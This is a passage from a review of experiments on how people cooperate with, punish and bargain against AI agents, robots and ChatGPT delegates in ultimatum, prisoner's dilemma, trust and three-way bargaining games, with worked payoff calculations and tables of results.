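Eng and Yam ran a supplemental study to see whether unsatisfied punishers take out their anger on innocent bystanders. They might, since people who feel cheated by another person often pass the unfairness on. *AI-Induced Indifference* (2024) found a different kind of spillover. Participants first received an unfair share of money or tasks from either an AI or a person. In a second game, they could pay to punish somebody who had acted selfishly. They were less inclined to do so if an AI had treated them unfairly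 than if a person had. The researchers suggest that people blame the AI less, and then care less about punishing the next offender. If so, this harms people who rely on others to stand up to cheats.

### Why the old and new results differ

The newer experiments also disagree with one another. Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza (2026) found that people were more willing to accept an unfair offer from an AI than from a human. The partner proposed to keep 90 cents of a dollar and give the participant 10 cents, with real money, according to UCD Michael Smurfit Graduate Business School's *People act more rationally when interacting with AI*. TechRound reports that 49.2 percent accepted this offer from the supposed AI and 37.5 percent accepted it from a human.

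By contrast, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found in *Ultimatum Bargaining* that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. It generally made no difference whether the algorithm imitated human behaviour or maximised its own gains, or whether participants received an explanation of it.

| Offer | Rejected from a person | Rejected from a machine |
|---|---|---|
| $2 out of $10 (Sanfey and colleagues) | 49% | about 17% |
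| $1 out of $10 (Sanfey and colleagues) | 60% | about 34% |
| $0.10 out of $1 (Vijayakumar and colleagues) | 62.5% | 50.8% |

The size of the stakes probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The amounts in the last two rows of the table differ tenfold, but people rejected a human's 90–10 offer at almost the same rate. Fehr and Gächter also found that raising the stakes changes little in dealings between people. The two rows differ in how people treated the machine, but even that difference is uncertain because the older figure comes from 19 people answering two offers each.

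Sanfey's design may have made participants unusually forgiving of the computer. They had just met the ten people whose photographs they saw, and they faced humans and the computer in random order within the same session. They could therefore compare the computer with a person who had apparently just treated them unfairly. An experiment that gives each participant only one kind of partner avoids that comparison.

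The kind of machine matters as well, mainly through what people believe it can do, since it makes little sense to be angry at a partner that could not have acted differently. *The role of social cognition in decision making* (Frith and Singer, 2008) describes an experiment in which people played rock–paper–scissors against an opponent labelled human or computer. The moves were equally random in both cases, but players described the "human" as having beliefs and intentions and the "computer" as following some prior design.

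People seem to hold a machine more responsible when they see it as able to choose. In *When your boss is a robot* (2022), participants received negative feedback from a robot supervisor. Those who saw more agency in the robot judged it more abusive and more readily retaliated by switching it off. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination*, Xu, Yu and Peng (2022) found that people had less desire to punish a biased algorithm than a biased person, but that this desire grew as the algorithm seemed more human.

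Vijayakumar and colleagues complicate this explanation. Their participants saw AI as driven by reason and humans as driven by emotion, which partly accounted for their greater willingness to accept 10 cents from the AI. An AI can therefore seem capable of choosing and still escape punishment if people think it was only calculating, because a calculated offer may not seem contemptuous enough to be an insult. None of these experiments separately varied the beliefs that an AI can choose and that it is driven by reason, so they can't show which matters more.

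The year of the experiment explains less than it might seem to. *AI-Induced Indifference* found the same effect before and after ChatGPT's release. Alexander Eng's CV, last updated in April 2023, lists a paper with Yam, "Machine morality and punishment", as already submitted to the journal that published their 2026 article. If that was an earlier version, some of the data are from the first months of ChatGPT or before it. Growing familiarity with chatbots may still have changed how people react, but publication dates are a poor guide to that change.

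The experiments may also have differed in what participants believed about the machine's money. Von Schenk and colleagues found that earlier studies varied widely in what they told participants about it. This matters to someone who wants to punish the machine, because a refusal can't hurt a partner that has nothing to lose.

### What punishing a machine can achieve

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,559 people in two studies about giving AI systems and robots legal personhood. Respondents wanted to punish automated agents, although they attributed no mental states to them and did not believe that punishment would deter the agents or deliver retribution.

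People may punish to let out anger. The impunity game tests this by changing the ultimatum game so that a responder who refuses an offer still gets nothing, but the proposer keeps their share. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* found that people rarely refused under this rule, even though they reported more anger than in the ultimatum game. Frowning at an offer also did not predict refusing it. The paper concluded that people reject unfair offers when doing so affects the proposer, and that anger is not the reason.

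If nobody receives the machine's $8, punishing the machine would be hard to explain, because a refusal costs the responder $2 and costs nobody else anything. This is effectively an impunity game. Yet Yamagishi and colleagues found in 2009 that about 40 percent of participants in such games rejected unfair offers, even though the proposer lost nothing. People who punish machines may be making the same kind of protest, or they may believe that the machine does lose something. The weaker satisfaction in some of Eng and Yam's studies fits both explanations.

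If the aim is only to feel better, there are easier ways than punishing the AI. PsyPost's *People who feel treated unfairly often target uninvolved outsiders instead of perpetrators* describes an experiment in which people who had received an unfair share could write a complaint to the person responsible. Writing it calmed them, and they treated others more fairly afterwards, whether or not the message was delivered. The culprit was human, but since even undelivered complaints helped, writing one might work just as well when the culprit is an AI.

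Punishment can also change what a machine does later if the machine learns from people's responses, though not in a one-shot game against a fixed program. In *Do people think fast or slow when training AI*, some participants in an ultimatum game knew that their choices would train an AI to answer proposals in a later session. They rejected unfair offers, although accepting every offer would have maximised their earnings both immediately and later.

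The rejection rates in the table show how much such lessons could matter to an AI that learns to make offers. Suppose the AI's only goal is to maximise its earnings, and people always accept an even split, as Sanfey's participants did. Splitting evenly then earns $5 out of every $10, and keeping $9 earns more only if at least 56 percent of people accept. Vijayakumar and colleagues' participants accepted the AI's offer 49 percent of the time, so it would average about $4.40 and do better by splitting evenly. Sanfey's participants accepted the computer's $1 offers about two-thirds of the time, so the computer would average about $5.90 and do better by keeping $9. A person who made the same offer to them would have averaged only $3.60.

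Even a moderate drop in people's willingness to punish could therefore make unfairness profitable for an AI. The person who refuses an unfair offer gives up their share, while the benefit goes to whoever deals with the AI next. The public goods game has the same problem, since punishing a free rider costs the punisher and helps the group.

The calculation works only if the AI's developers let it learn from refusals and don't prefer a greedy agent that occasionally loses a deal. If an apology and a promise of fairer offers are enough to make people feel that justice has been done, a company can script both without changing the agent's offers. Dolan suggests that organisations may need systems that communicate accountability, but users benefit from the promise only if the system keeps it.

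Finally, punishing an AI can cost its owner money, and the owner can change the AI's aims. Ozkes and colleagues found that participants were more willing to give up higher payoffs when a person benefited from the algorithm's earnings. They may have wanted to punish a real person, but because they both made and answered offers, they may equally have been acting generously towards that person. If the owner had no part in the offer, refusing it punishes a bystander.

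Whether refusing an AI agent's offer hurts the agent's owner depends on the deal. A shopper who turns down an overpriced quote from a company's sales agent costs the company a sale, much as in the ultimatum game. But if a customer turns down a refund agent's offer of $2 on a $10 claim and then gives up, the company keeps the whole $10. The refusal, meant as punishment, leaves the company $2 better off and the customer $2 worse off than if the customer had accepted.

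## Repeated dealings, promises and threats

Someone who refuses a greedy offer in a one-shot game gives up what was offered, and if the proposer learns to be fairer, only the proposer's next partner benefits. When the same two players meet repeatedly, the one who refused can benefit from better offers later. Repetition therefore gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, provided the partner won't tolerate anything else.

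### What another round is worth

The prisoner's dilemma in *Playing Against the Machine*, by Anwar and Georgalos, gives each player 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the other gets nothing, so a selfish player defects in a single game.

Now suppose that after every round there is an 80 percent chance of another. The game then lasts 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds on average, the current one and four more. Against a partner who starts by cooperating, a player can expect:

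- 30 × 5 = 150 points from steady cooperation
- 37 + 17 × 4 = 105 points from defecting throughout, if the partner responds by never cooperating again
- 37 × 5 = 185 points from defecting throughout, if the partner always forgives

Game theorists use the name grim trigger for the unforgiving strategy of cooperating until the partner defects and then never cooperating again. Tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, starts with cooperation and then copies the partner's last move. Defecting throughout against tit-for-tat also earns 105. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation earns 37 in the first round, nothing in the second and 30 in each round after that, for an expected total of 133. Either way, the defector earns less than 150.

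A threat to stop cooperating deters a selfish player only if another round is likely enough. With these payoffs, the chance must be at least 35 percent for grim trigger to work.

The player doesn't need to be very confident that the partner will cooperate, though. Suppose both players are limited to grim trigger or always defecting, and neither knows which the other will choose. Playing grim trigger earns a player 45 points more than always defecting if the partner also plays grim trigger (150 instead of 105), and 17 points less if the partner always defects (68 instead of 85). Grim trigger therefore has the higher expected score if the player thinks the chance of a grim-trigger partner is above 17 in 62, or about 27 percent.

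An AI that never retaliates removes the reason to cooperate. Its partner earns 35 points more by defecting every time, while the AI, or whoever receives its points, gets nothing. Together they earn 185 points instead of the 300 they would have earned by cooperating throughout. This doesn't require ill will towards machines, since a selfish player would treat an endlessly forgiving person the same way.

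The AI also doesn't have to retaliate every time. Suppose it answers each defection with a single defection, but only with some probability. Always defecting then earns 185 points minus 80 times that probability, so it stops being the better strategy once the probability passes about 44 percent.

People cooperate more when they expect to meet the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human players cooperated in 56.1 percent of decisions with a fixed partner and in 28.5 percent when partners changed. Most of the language models tested hardly adjusted. Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93 to 88 percent when partners changed, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, so it never retaliated against a partner who defected.

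### One conversation with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos ran the game above with 234 people from student participant pools in Lancaster and Birmingham between March and June 2026. Everyone played seven games of uncertain length. Three groups played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and were told so in the instructions. The AI had no memory of earlier games. One of these groups could not talk to it, another chatted with it for up to three minutes before the first round of each game, and the last chatted with it for up to two minutes before every round. The fourth group played against other participants, with 40 seconds of chat before every round. Points from one randomly chosen game were worth eight pence each, so the difference between 150 and 105 points was £3.60.

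A single chat before the game raised participants' cooperation with the AI from 49 to 84 percent. Chatting before every round raised it to 85 percent, so nearly all of the benefit came from the first chat. Participants who chatted before every round with another person cooperated 76 percent of the time. The eight-point difference could just about be due to chance, and it shrank to three points in the last three games. Once people could talk to their partner, there was no sign that they cooperated less with an AI than with a person.

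Because no group played another person in silence, the experiment can't show whether a penalty exists without talk, or whether talk helps more with an AI than with a person. The two AI groups that could chat were also in Lancaster, while the other two groups were in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos expect this to make no difference, and a change of campus probably wouldn't account for a jump of 35 points, though it could more easily account for a difference of eight.

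The chat changed people's opening move. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in about nine games out of ten or more, whichever group it was playing. Only 50 to 65 percent of people in the silent group did the same, compared with 85 to 93 percent of those who chatted before every round. In the silent group, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34 percent in the first three games to 52 percent in the last three. These participants seem to have slowly learned from experience what the others had learned in one conversation.

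The people who tried to take advantage of the silent AI mostly lost points by doing so. Cooperation broke down in 64 percent of that group's games, and the person defected first in almost all of them. GPT-5.2 played a strategy very close to tit-for-tat and punished nearly every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average. Against such a partner, a person who defects throughout can expect about 105 points instead of 150.

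### Reading a strategy from someone's moves

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people were following. They started with six candidates and calculated how likely each participant's moves would be if that person followed each strategy but slipped in a certain share of rounds. They then looked for the mix of strategies and the slip rate that made all participants' moves together most likely.

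For example, suppose people depart from their strategy 10 percent of the time. In a four-round game, the partner cooperates, defects, then cooperates twice, while the participant cooperates twice, defects, then cooperates again. Tit-for-tat predicts all four of the participant's moves, so their probability under that strategy is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Unconditional cooperation gets the third move wrong and grim trigger gets the fourth wrong, so the probability under each is 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.07, one-ninth of the probability under tit-for-tat.

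If the partner never defects and the participant cooperates in every round, all three strategies predict exactly these moves, so the game can't show which one the participant was using.

| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant cooperated | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
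| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Two other conditional strategies | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

Each row after the first gives the estimated share of people using one strategy. Anwar and Georgalos compare the last two columns and conclude that people reciprocate with a person but cooperate unconditionally with an AI.

They attach a serious caution to the estimates. Only rounds that follow a defection help to tell the strategies apart, and in the two AI groups that could chat, fewer than one round in six followed one. The gap between 40 and 15 percent for unconditional cooperation has a p-value of 0.062 and a 95 percent interval from −1 to 52 percentage points. The drop in tit-for-tat from 40 percent to zero is much less likely to be due to chance. Even if the estimates are right, 54 percent of the people who chatted with the AI before every round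 were using some conditional strategy. After a single chat, the most common conditional strategy was grim trigger, the least forgiving on the list.

The conclusion has also reversed once already, which is another reason to doubt it. A draft from March 2026 had no human pairs of its own and used those from an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler. People in that experiment who chatted before every round almost always cooperated, mostly unconditionally, while cooperation with the AI levelled off at around 82 percent. The draft concluded that people hedge with an AI and don't trust it the way they trust each other. Participants' cooperation with the AI looks much the same in the later version, but the new human pairs cooperated only 76 percent of the time. Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs cooperated 90 percent of the time, even though their game randomly garbled one move in ten, which should have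 made cooperation harder. Nobody has explained that gap, so for now the claim that people reciprocate less strictly with an AI depends on which human pairs are used for comparison.

### Promises, and threats that are half bluff

Human pairs typically exchanged a couple of words per chat and never stated a threat or a condition, while GPT-5.2 wrote at length. It threatened to punish defection in 96 percent of the chats before a game and promised to cooperate in 98 percent. The people talking to it made threats in 11 percent of those chats.

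Anwar and Georgalos report that promises to cooperate as long as the other player did were kept in 94 to 98 percent of cases, while threats were carried out in only half of the 108 cases where the partner had defected. They take this as a sign that people feel bound by a promise even to a machine. But the AI made almost all of these promises and threats, so the figures mainly show that the AI kept its promises and carried out about half its threats when its partner defected. In the group that chatted before every round, people made only about 14 of the 558 threats. People in that group did follow 22 of the 26 rules they stated, which is encouraging, but 26 is far too few to settle anything.

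By the calculation above, an AI that retaliates half the time gives users barely enough reason to cooperate. A user who always defects earns 145 points, five fewer than by always cooperating. If the AI carried out its threats slightly less often, a selfish user who noticed would do better to defect every time. GPT-5.2's actual replies were less regular than this simple rule, so the margin is only a rough guide.

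Better evidence on whether people keep their word to an AI comes from *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), which reports an experiment using a six-round prisoner's dilemma. When the partner proposed cooperation at the start, 80 to 90 percent of participants agreed, and more than 75 percent kept their promise. Between 60 and 80 percent kept proposing, promising and choosing cooperation with a partner who did the same, whether that partner was a person or an AI.

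Messages also increased cooperation with machines before language models existed. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, built an algorithm that learns within a few rounds which of several strategies works with a given partner. It could also send messages from a fixed list, such as proposals and threats, and it based them on the strategy it was about to play. In the final experiment, 66 people played three different repeated games with one another or with the algorithm, without knowing whether their partner was human. Being able to send messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, both in human pairs and in pairs of a person and the algorithm.

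The algorithm sent more threats and more hateful messages than people did, and less praise, but it won cooperation by being dependable. It usually did what it proposed, while many people broke their word. After both players had cooperated a couple of times in a row, the algorithm kept cooperating, while many people defected, which almost always left them worse off. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as pairs of algorithms if people had kept their word and continued cooperating as reliably as the algorithm did.

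### An agent that is too nice

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), talking did not protect the friendliest agents. In the experiment, 1,152 participants played a prisoner's dilemma against other people or against agents running on a language model, and knew which they faced. The two players exchanged two rounds of messages before each choice. Each agent had a cooperative persona that aimed to help the human, a selfish one, or a fair one that weighed its own interest against the common interest and leaned slightly towards its own.

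People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents, and less still with the selfish ones. The cooperative agents always kept their promises, and participants rated them as more trustworthy and likeable than humans but still took advantage of them.

Participants had a new partner every round, so fear of retaliation from the same partner can't explain why the fair agents did better. Wang and colleagues point to norms. They paid participants for correctly guessing how often others in their group cooperated, and these guesses predicted a person's own cooperation better than anything else they measured. People playing fair agents expected more cooperation from their fellow participants than any other group did, including people in human pairs. People playing cooperative agents were split between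 expecting others to return the kindness and expecting them to exploit it. These results fit Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a social norm only if they think others follow it. People apparently don't agree on how to treat an agent that will accept anything.

Wang and colleagues also found that cooperation was highest with agents that occasionally broke their promises. This finding comes from a curve that pools three kinds of agent that talked and reasoned differently, so it can't show that the occasional broken promises increased cooperation. A fair agent breaks promises to protect its own interests, and people may respect it for protecting itself rather than for breaking promises.

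Overall, participants broke agreements with agents more often than with people. Fair agents reached human levels of cooperation partly because they made more agreements.

### The cost of saying "I am a bot"

Crandall's algorithm had the advantage that people did not know they were playing with a machine. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues used the version without messages and told participants, truthfully or falsely, whether their partner was a human or a machine. The 698 participants each played at least 50 rounds.

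Participants who believed that their partner was a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less. There was no clear difference in the first round, but a gap appeared in the second and held whether the partner had just cooperated or defected, so people were slower both to reward a supposed bot and to forgive it. The gap remained after fifty rounds. Another 190 participants read beforehand that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this advice did not change their behavior.

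The bot also adapted, using a running estimate of the payoff it can achieve. This estimate starts at the level of full mutual cooperation, and the lower it falls, the less the bot tries to establish cooperation. The estimate fell with every human partner, and fell further with those who knew they were facing a bot. People lost out too, since participants who cooperated more tended to earn more, whether their partner was a bot or a person.

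Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues would let the people who deal with bots decide whether bots may pass as human. They note that a bot cannot ask its partner for permission to hide, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. People would instead have to agree in advance to a general policy of being deceived in certain settings. The researchers compare this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen, but concede that blind auditions improve both fairness and efficiency, while hiding a bot involves a trade-off between efficiency and people's dignity.

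That trade-off looks less necessary than it did in 2019. Participants in the studies by Anwar and Georgalos and by Wang and colleagues all knew when they were playing an AI, yet the penalty disappeared with some kinds of agent. The ten-point loss from disclosure occurred with a silent bot.

### Robots across the table

For *Reciprocity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2016), Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues had 60 people in New Zealand play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma face to face with a small humanoid robot or with an actor posing as another participant. Each person played once against a partner playing tit-for-tat and once against a partner that cooperated in a random half of the rounds.

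People cooperated with the robot in 4.15 rounds out of ten on average and with the human in 5.82. Yet they matched their partner's previous move about equally often, 5.3 times with the robot and 5.1 with the human. Sandoval and colleagues read this as less cooperation but equal reciprocity. That would match the case in the opening section where people start out giving less weight to the machine's payoff but respond equally to kindness. But the measure is too crude to support this reading, because someone who ignored the partner that played at random would still match its last move about half the time.

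Participants made 5.7 cooperative moves out of ten with a tit-for-tat partner and 4.2 with a random one. Tit-for-tat also left both the participants and the pair as a whole with more money. People's reluctance to cooperate with a robot reduced the robot's earnings. Pairs that included a robot earned less in total, but participants' own earnings did not clearly differ.

Maggioni and Rossignoli (2021), in *If it Looks like a Human and Speaks like a Human*, had about 500 students in Milan play against either a person or the same model of robot, given a voice. In each round a player could keep three euros or give them up so that the partner received six. For half of the students, the partner apologized, reprimanded them or expressed disappointment aloud after any round that had not ended in mutual cooperation. These remarks did not affect anyone's payoff. Students cooperated less with the robot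 overall, but the remarks raised cooperation, and there was no sign that they worked less well from the robot than from the person.

Zanatto, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating cooperation with robotic peers*, found that people reciprocated both a robot's cooperation and its selfishness. People preferred a mute robot when payoffs were high and a more humanlike one when payoffs were low.

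### Where the penalty survives

The experiments that find a lasting penalty in repeated play differ in several ways from those that don't, but the pattern is reasonably clear. The penalty lasted when the bot was silent and vanished when people could agree on a rule with a partner that was willing to enforce it. Talk was not enough for the cooperative agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which gave no sign that they would stand up for themselves. Retaliation without talk helps, as tit-for-tat did in New Zealand, but people have to learn about it by suffering it, and in Anwar and Georgalos's silent group many were still learning in the seventh game. None of these experiments separately varied an openly labelled AI's talk and its readiness to retaliate, so how much each matters is a guess.

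People's behaviour probably also depends on what they think the machine's goal is. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma of indefinite length against algorithms that either imitated humans or maximised their own profit. Game theory gives a threshold beyond which cooperation should become likely, and this threshold predicted behaviour better when the opponent was the profit-maximiser. People may play more strategically when they think their opponent is maximising its own profit.

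*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the idea that a shared future protects cooperation. In one-shot laboratory games, people cooperated as readily with an artificial agent as with a person, but in repeated games they cooperated less readily with the agent. If the idea is right, the gap should have appeared in the one-shot games instead. The limited number of rounds may partly explain this. When players can see the end coming, cooperating in the last round can't bring any later benefit, which weakens the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

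The result also resembles that of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, where people treated supposed bots and supposed humans alike on the opening move and differently only afterwards. An opening move depends on what a player expects of the partner, while later moves respond to what the partner has done. People most often treat machines less generously when responding, as the second movers did in the American trust game. This can't be the full explanation, because Karpus and colleagues found a gap in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, where each player moves only once.

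Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues asked participants what they expected their partner to do. Those who expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to defect against an artificial agent than against a human, even though the agent was playing on behalf of another person.

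## When the AI acts for another person

Many AI agents act on behalf of somebody else, as the artificial agent did in Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues' games. A shopping assistant spends a customer's money and a sales agent earns money for a company, so taking advantage of either agent costs the customer or the company money.

Experiments can test two different things when an AI acts for another person. Comparing an AI that earns for a person with one that earns for nobody shows whether having an owner protects the AI. Comparing the first AI with its owner acting directly shows what people lose by sending an AI in their place. Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from confusing these two comparisons.

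### Who keeps the machine's money

In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people shared more with a machine when a human received its earnings. For each type of recipient, the researchers also estimated how much weight people put on the partner's payoff and how much that weight changed after a kind or unkind move.

The 899 people who made decisions each played 30 rounds of one game with one type of partner. Some played a dictator game, and the others were second movers in the reciprocity game from the opening section. An algorithm trained on the choices of human first movers generated the machine's moves, so they were about as kind as a person's.

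| Who receives the partner's earnings | Weight on a partner who is behind | Added by a kind move | Added by an unkind move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human partner | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| A person, through a machine | 0.24 to 0.25 | no clear difference from a human partner | no clear difference from a human partner |
| The machine, nobody, or not stated | −0.01 to 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.01 | −0.06 to −0.03 |

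A weight of 0.35 means that someone who is ahead would give up about 53 pence to raise a human partner's payoff by £1. They would give up about 31 pence if the partner were a machine acting for a person, and almost nothing if the machine had no human recipient.

People therefore gave less to a person behind a machine from the start, but a kind move by the machine seems to have counted about as much as a kind move by a human. The evidence that reciprocity was intact is limited, because it was weak even between humans, so the machine had little to weaken. When no human received the money, reciprocity disappeared.

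Von Schenk and colleagues also sorted participants into types. With a human partner, 73 percent disliked being ahead and repaid kindness, compared with 52 to 58 percent when the partner was a machine acting for a person. The share of "spiteful" participants, who strongly preferred to be ahead, rose from 11 percent with a human partner to 55 percent when nobody received the machine's money. The label is harsh for that last group, because keeping money from the machine harmed no one.

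It made no detectable difference whether the money went to the programmer, who had done some work for it, or to an uninvolved participant. Participants may have cared only that some human received it, or they may have thought a fellow online worker just as deserving as a programmer.

### ChatGPT decides for the other player

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested what happens when a language model takes over a real person's decision. Their online experiment in the United Kingdom involved 3,552 people, of whom 2,905 played five games and 647 later tried to spot the AI's decisions. The model was the 30 January 2023 version of ChatGPT. Participants knew that the person it acted for would receive the earnings.

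In the main comparison, each participant made two choices, one in case the other person decided and one in case ChatGPT did. Four of the games appeared in earlier sections. The fifth is a coordination game in which both players pick one of five planets and earn more if they pick the same one.

| Participants' choice | When a person decides for the other side | When ChatGPT does |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the other side in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
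| Points returned after being trusted, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Pick the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest acceptable offer, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

Every change left the person behind ChatGPT worse off, although the last change was tiny. Participants answered for both kinds of partner side by side, so they could see what the researchers were comparing. This may have exaggerated the differences, as it may have in Sanfey's brain-scanning study.

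Ill will can't be the whole explanation, because participants also played less predictably with ChatGPT in the coordination game. In that game, nobody gains by picking a different planet from their partner, and there is no kindness to return. Participants seem to have been unsure what ChatGPT would do, and they had reason to be, since it rarely picked the most popular planet, Earth. Distrust in the trust game was also partly justified, because ChatGPT often trusted others but returned little when others trusted it.

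Dvorak and colleagues conclude that reciprocity doesn't seem to explain the losses, because their index of it was 0.63 with a human and 0.62 with the AI. But the index averages the points people return after being trusted and the lowest offer they will accept, which moved in opposite directions, so it hides part of the change. Participants returned less to an AI that had trusted them, which suggests weaker positive reciprocity, and demanded slightly more from an AI that made them an offer, which suggests slightly stronger negative reciprocity. Like the American trust game, the study had no dictator game as a control.

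The person whose AI trusted someone gave up 2 points and got back 2.35 instead of 2.55, so their profit fell by more than a third, from 0.55 to 0.35 points.

The prisoner's dilemma shows that a represented person can lose in two ways. In this version each player gets 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 8 and a lone cooperator gets 1. ChatGPT always cooperated. With the cooperation rates in the table, a rough calculation gives these average earnings:

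- Two people playing each other earn about 4.4 points each.
- A person represented by ChatGPT would earn about 3.2 points if others cooperated with it as often as with a human.
- That person earns about 3.0 points at the rate at which others actually cooperated with it.
- Whoever plays against ChatGPT earns about 6.5 points.

People therefore earn about 1.4 points less when ChatGPT plays for them. Only about 0.3 of that comes from people treating the AI worse, and the rest comes from ChatGPT cooperating with everyone, including people who defect. This agrees with the simulations by Dvorak and colleagues, in which bringing in the AI raised average earnings in this game but mostly benefited the player who faced it. The ChatGPT of early 2023 was unusually generous, and newer models can be less forgiving; GPT-5.2 punished nearly every defection in the repeated games of the previous section.

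### When nobody can tell

In a third of the treatments, participants knew that the other person might have handed the decision to ChatGPT, but not whether this had happened, and they made a single choice for both cases. These participants scored 0.71 on an index that combines all seven decisions. Participants who knew they were facing a person scored 0.69, and those who knew they were facing ChatGPT scored 0.65.

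Most participants expected others to delegate, and people did delegate 41 percent of their decisions when they could hide it. If participants had weighed the chance that ChatGPT was deciding against the chance that a person was, their choices should have fallen somewhere between those for a person and those for ChatGPT. They seem instead to have given the other side the benefit of the doubt.

Participants also delegated slightly less, 38 percent of the time, when the other side would know. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that participants foresaw the reaction. The difference was only three percentage points, so most people who wanted to delegate did so anyway. Delegating also spared them from writing a short justification for their decision, so it may have appealed to them even if it lowered their payoffs in the games.

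People who let ChatGPT choose for them would have been hard to catch. When the 647 judges saw only the choices, they could not reliably tell which were ChatGPT's, except in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56 percent of the time. When they could also read the reasons given for each choice, they did better in every game except the coordination game, because ChatGPT's reasons tended to be technical and to refer often to expected payoffs.

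People treated ChatGPT no better when it was made more like the person it represented. Some participants first answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT played as a person with those answers. Others doubted that this version represented the person adequately. People who had used ChatGPT before reacted much like those who had not.

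### Bargaining in threes

In a negotiation with more than two parties, people can treat an AI worse by offering it less or by leaving it out of the deal. Godazgar and colleagues could measure both in an experiment where three players divided 12 points, whose value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Any two players could settle the division by agreeing on it for ten seconds, so the third could end up with nothing.

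In groups containing both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.73 per round and players labelled Human earned £0.88, a gap of about 18 percent. The gap was 22 pence in groups with one "AI" and two "Humans", and 12 pence in groups with two "AIs" and one "Human".

Godazgar and colleagues split average earnings into two parts: how often a player was in the final agreement and how much the player got when included.

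| | Human label | AI label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| Average payoff when included | £0.996 | £0.873 | £0.123 |
| Average payoff over all rounds | £0.88 | £0.73 | £0.15 |

About 29 percent of the 15-pence gap comes from exclusion and 71 percent from worse terms. The difference in inclusion multiplied by the two groups' average payoff when included is 0.047 × £0.935, or about 4.4 pence. The difference in payoff when included multiplied by the groups' average rate of inclusion is £0.123 × 0.859, or about 10.6 pence.

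This arithmetic describes the gap but doesn't prove what caused each part, because bargaining decides both who is included and what they get. But two other results support the emphasis on terms. Even when all three players joined the agreement, those labelled AI received about 12 pence less. When a player labelled Human faced one opponent of each kind, their first proposal gave the one labelled Human an average of 3.3 points and the one labelled AI 2.4.

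The pattern was different in an earlier experiment with the same bargaining rules, where women earned less than men mainly because other players left them out. A rule that guarantees that AI representatives are included would therefore do little about most of the loss that Godazgar and colleagues measured.

The design depended on deception. Half the groups read that they might include AI agents trained on human play, and the other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent. In fact people made every move, so that players differed only in their labels, and the researchers revealed this at the end. Of the 2,227 participants who answered a question about whether the "AI" players were AI, 9 percent said they had doubted it. If the doubters paid less attention to the labels, the gap among people who believed them was slightly larger than reported.

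Godazgar and colleagues expected the gap to be smaller when the AI was acting for a person. It was 16 pence when the instructions described independent agents and 15 pence when they described delegates. After adjusting for differences between groups, they estimate that the delegate description narrowed the gap by 0.7 pence, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 8.4 pence to an increase of 6.9 pence. This is little evidence of a benefit, but the interval is wide enough to include a halving of the gap.

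### What people think an AI delegate should do

Worse treatment may reflect a different norm for AI. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, looked for one by asking participants to rate how socially appropriate each action is and paying them a bonus if their rating matched the most common one. The ratings show what people believe others approve of, one of the two beliefs in Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. The method doesn't measure the other, what people believe most others do.

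In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated how appropriate each of eleven ways of dividing £10 was in a dictator game. Half read that a person had made the division, and half that a person had delegated it to a language model. The equal split got the highest rating in both groups. But participants rated eight of the eleven divisions as less appropriate when the model made them, including every division that favoured the person it acted for.

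Approval of the equal split was about 0.2 lower when an AI made the decision, on a scale from −1 to 1 where neighbouring answers are two-thirds of a point apart. This is equivalent to three in ten people choosing an answer one step lower. Since even a fair split lost approval, people may object to handing the decision to an AI as well as to what the AI decides.

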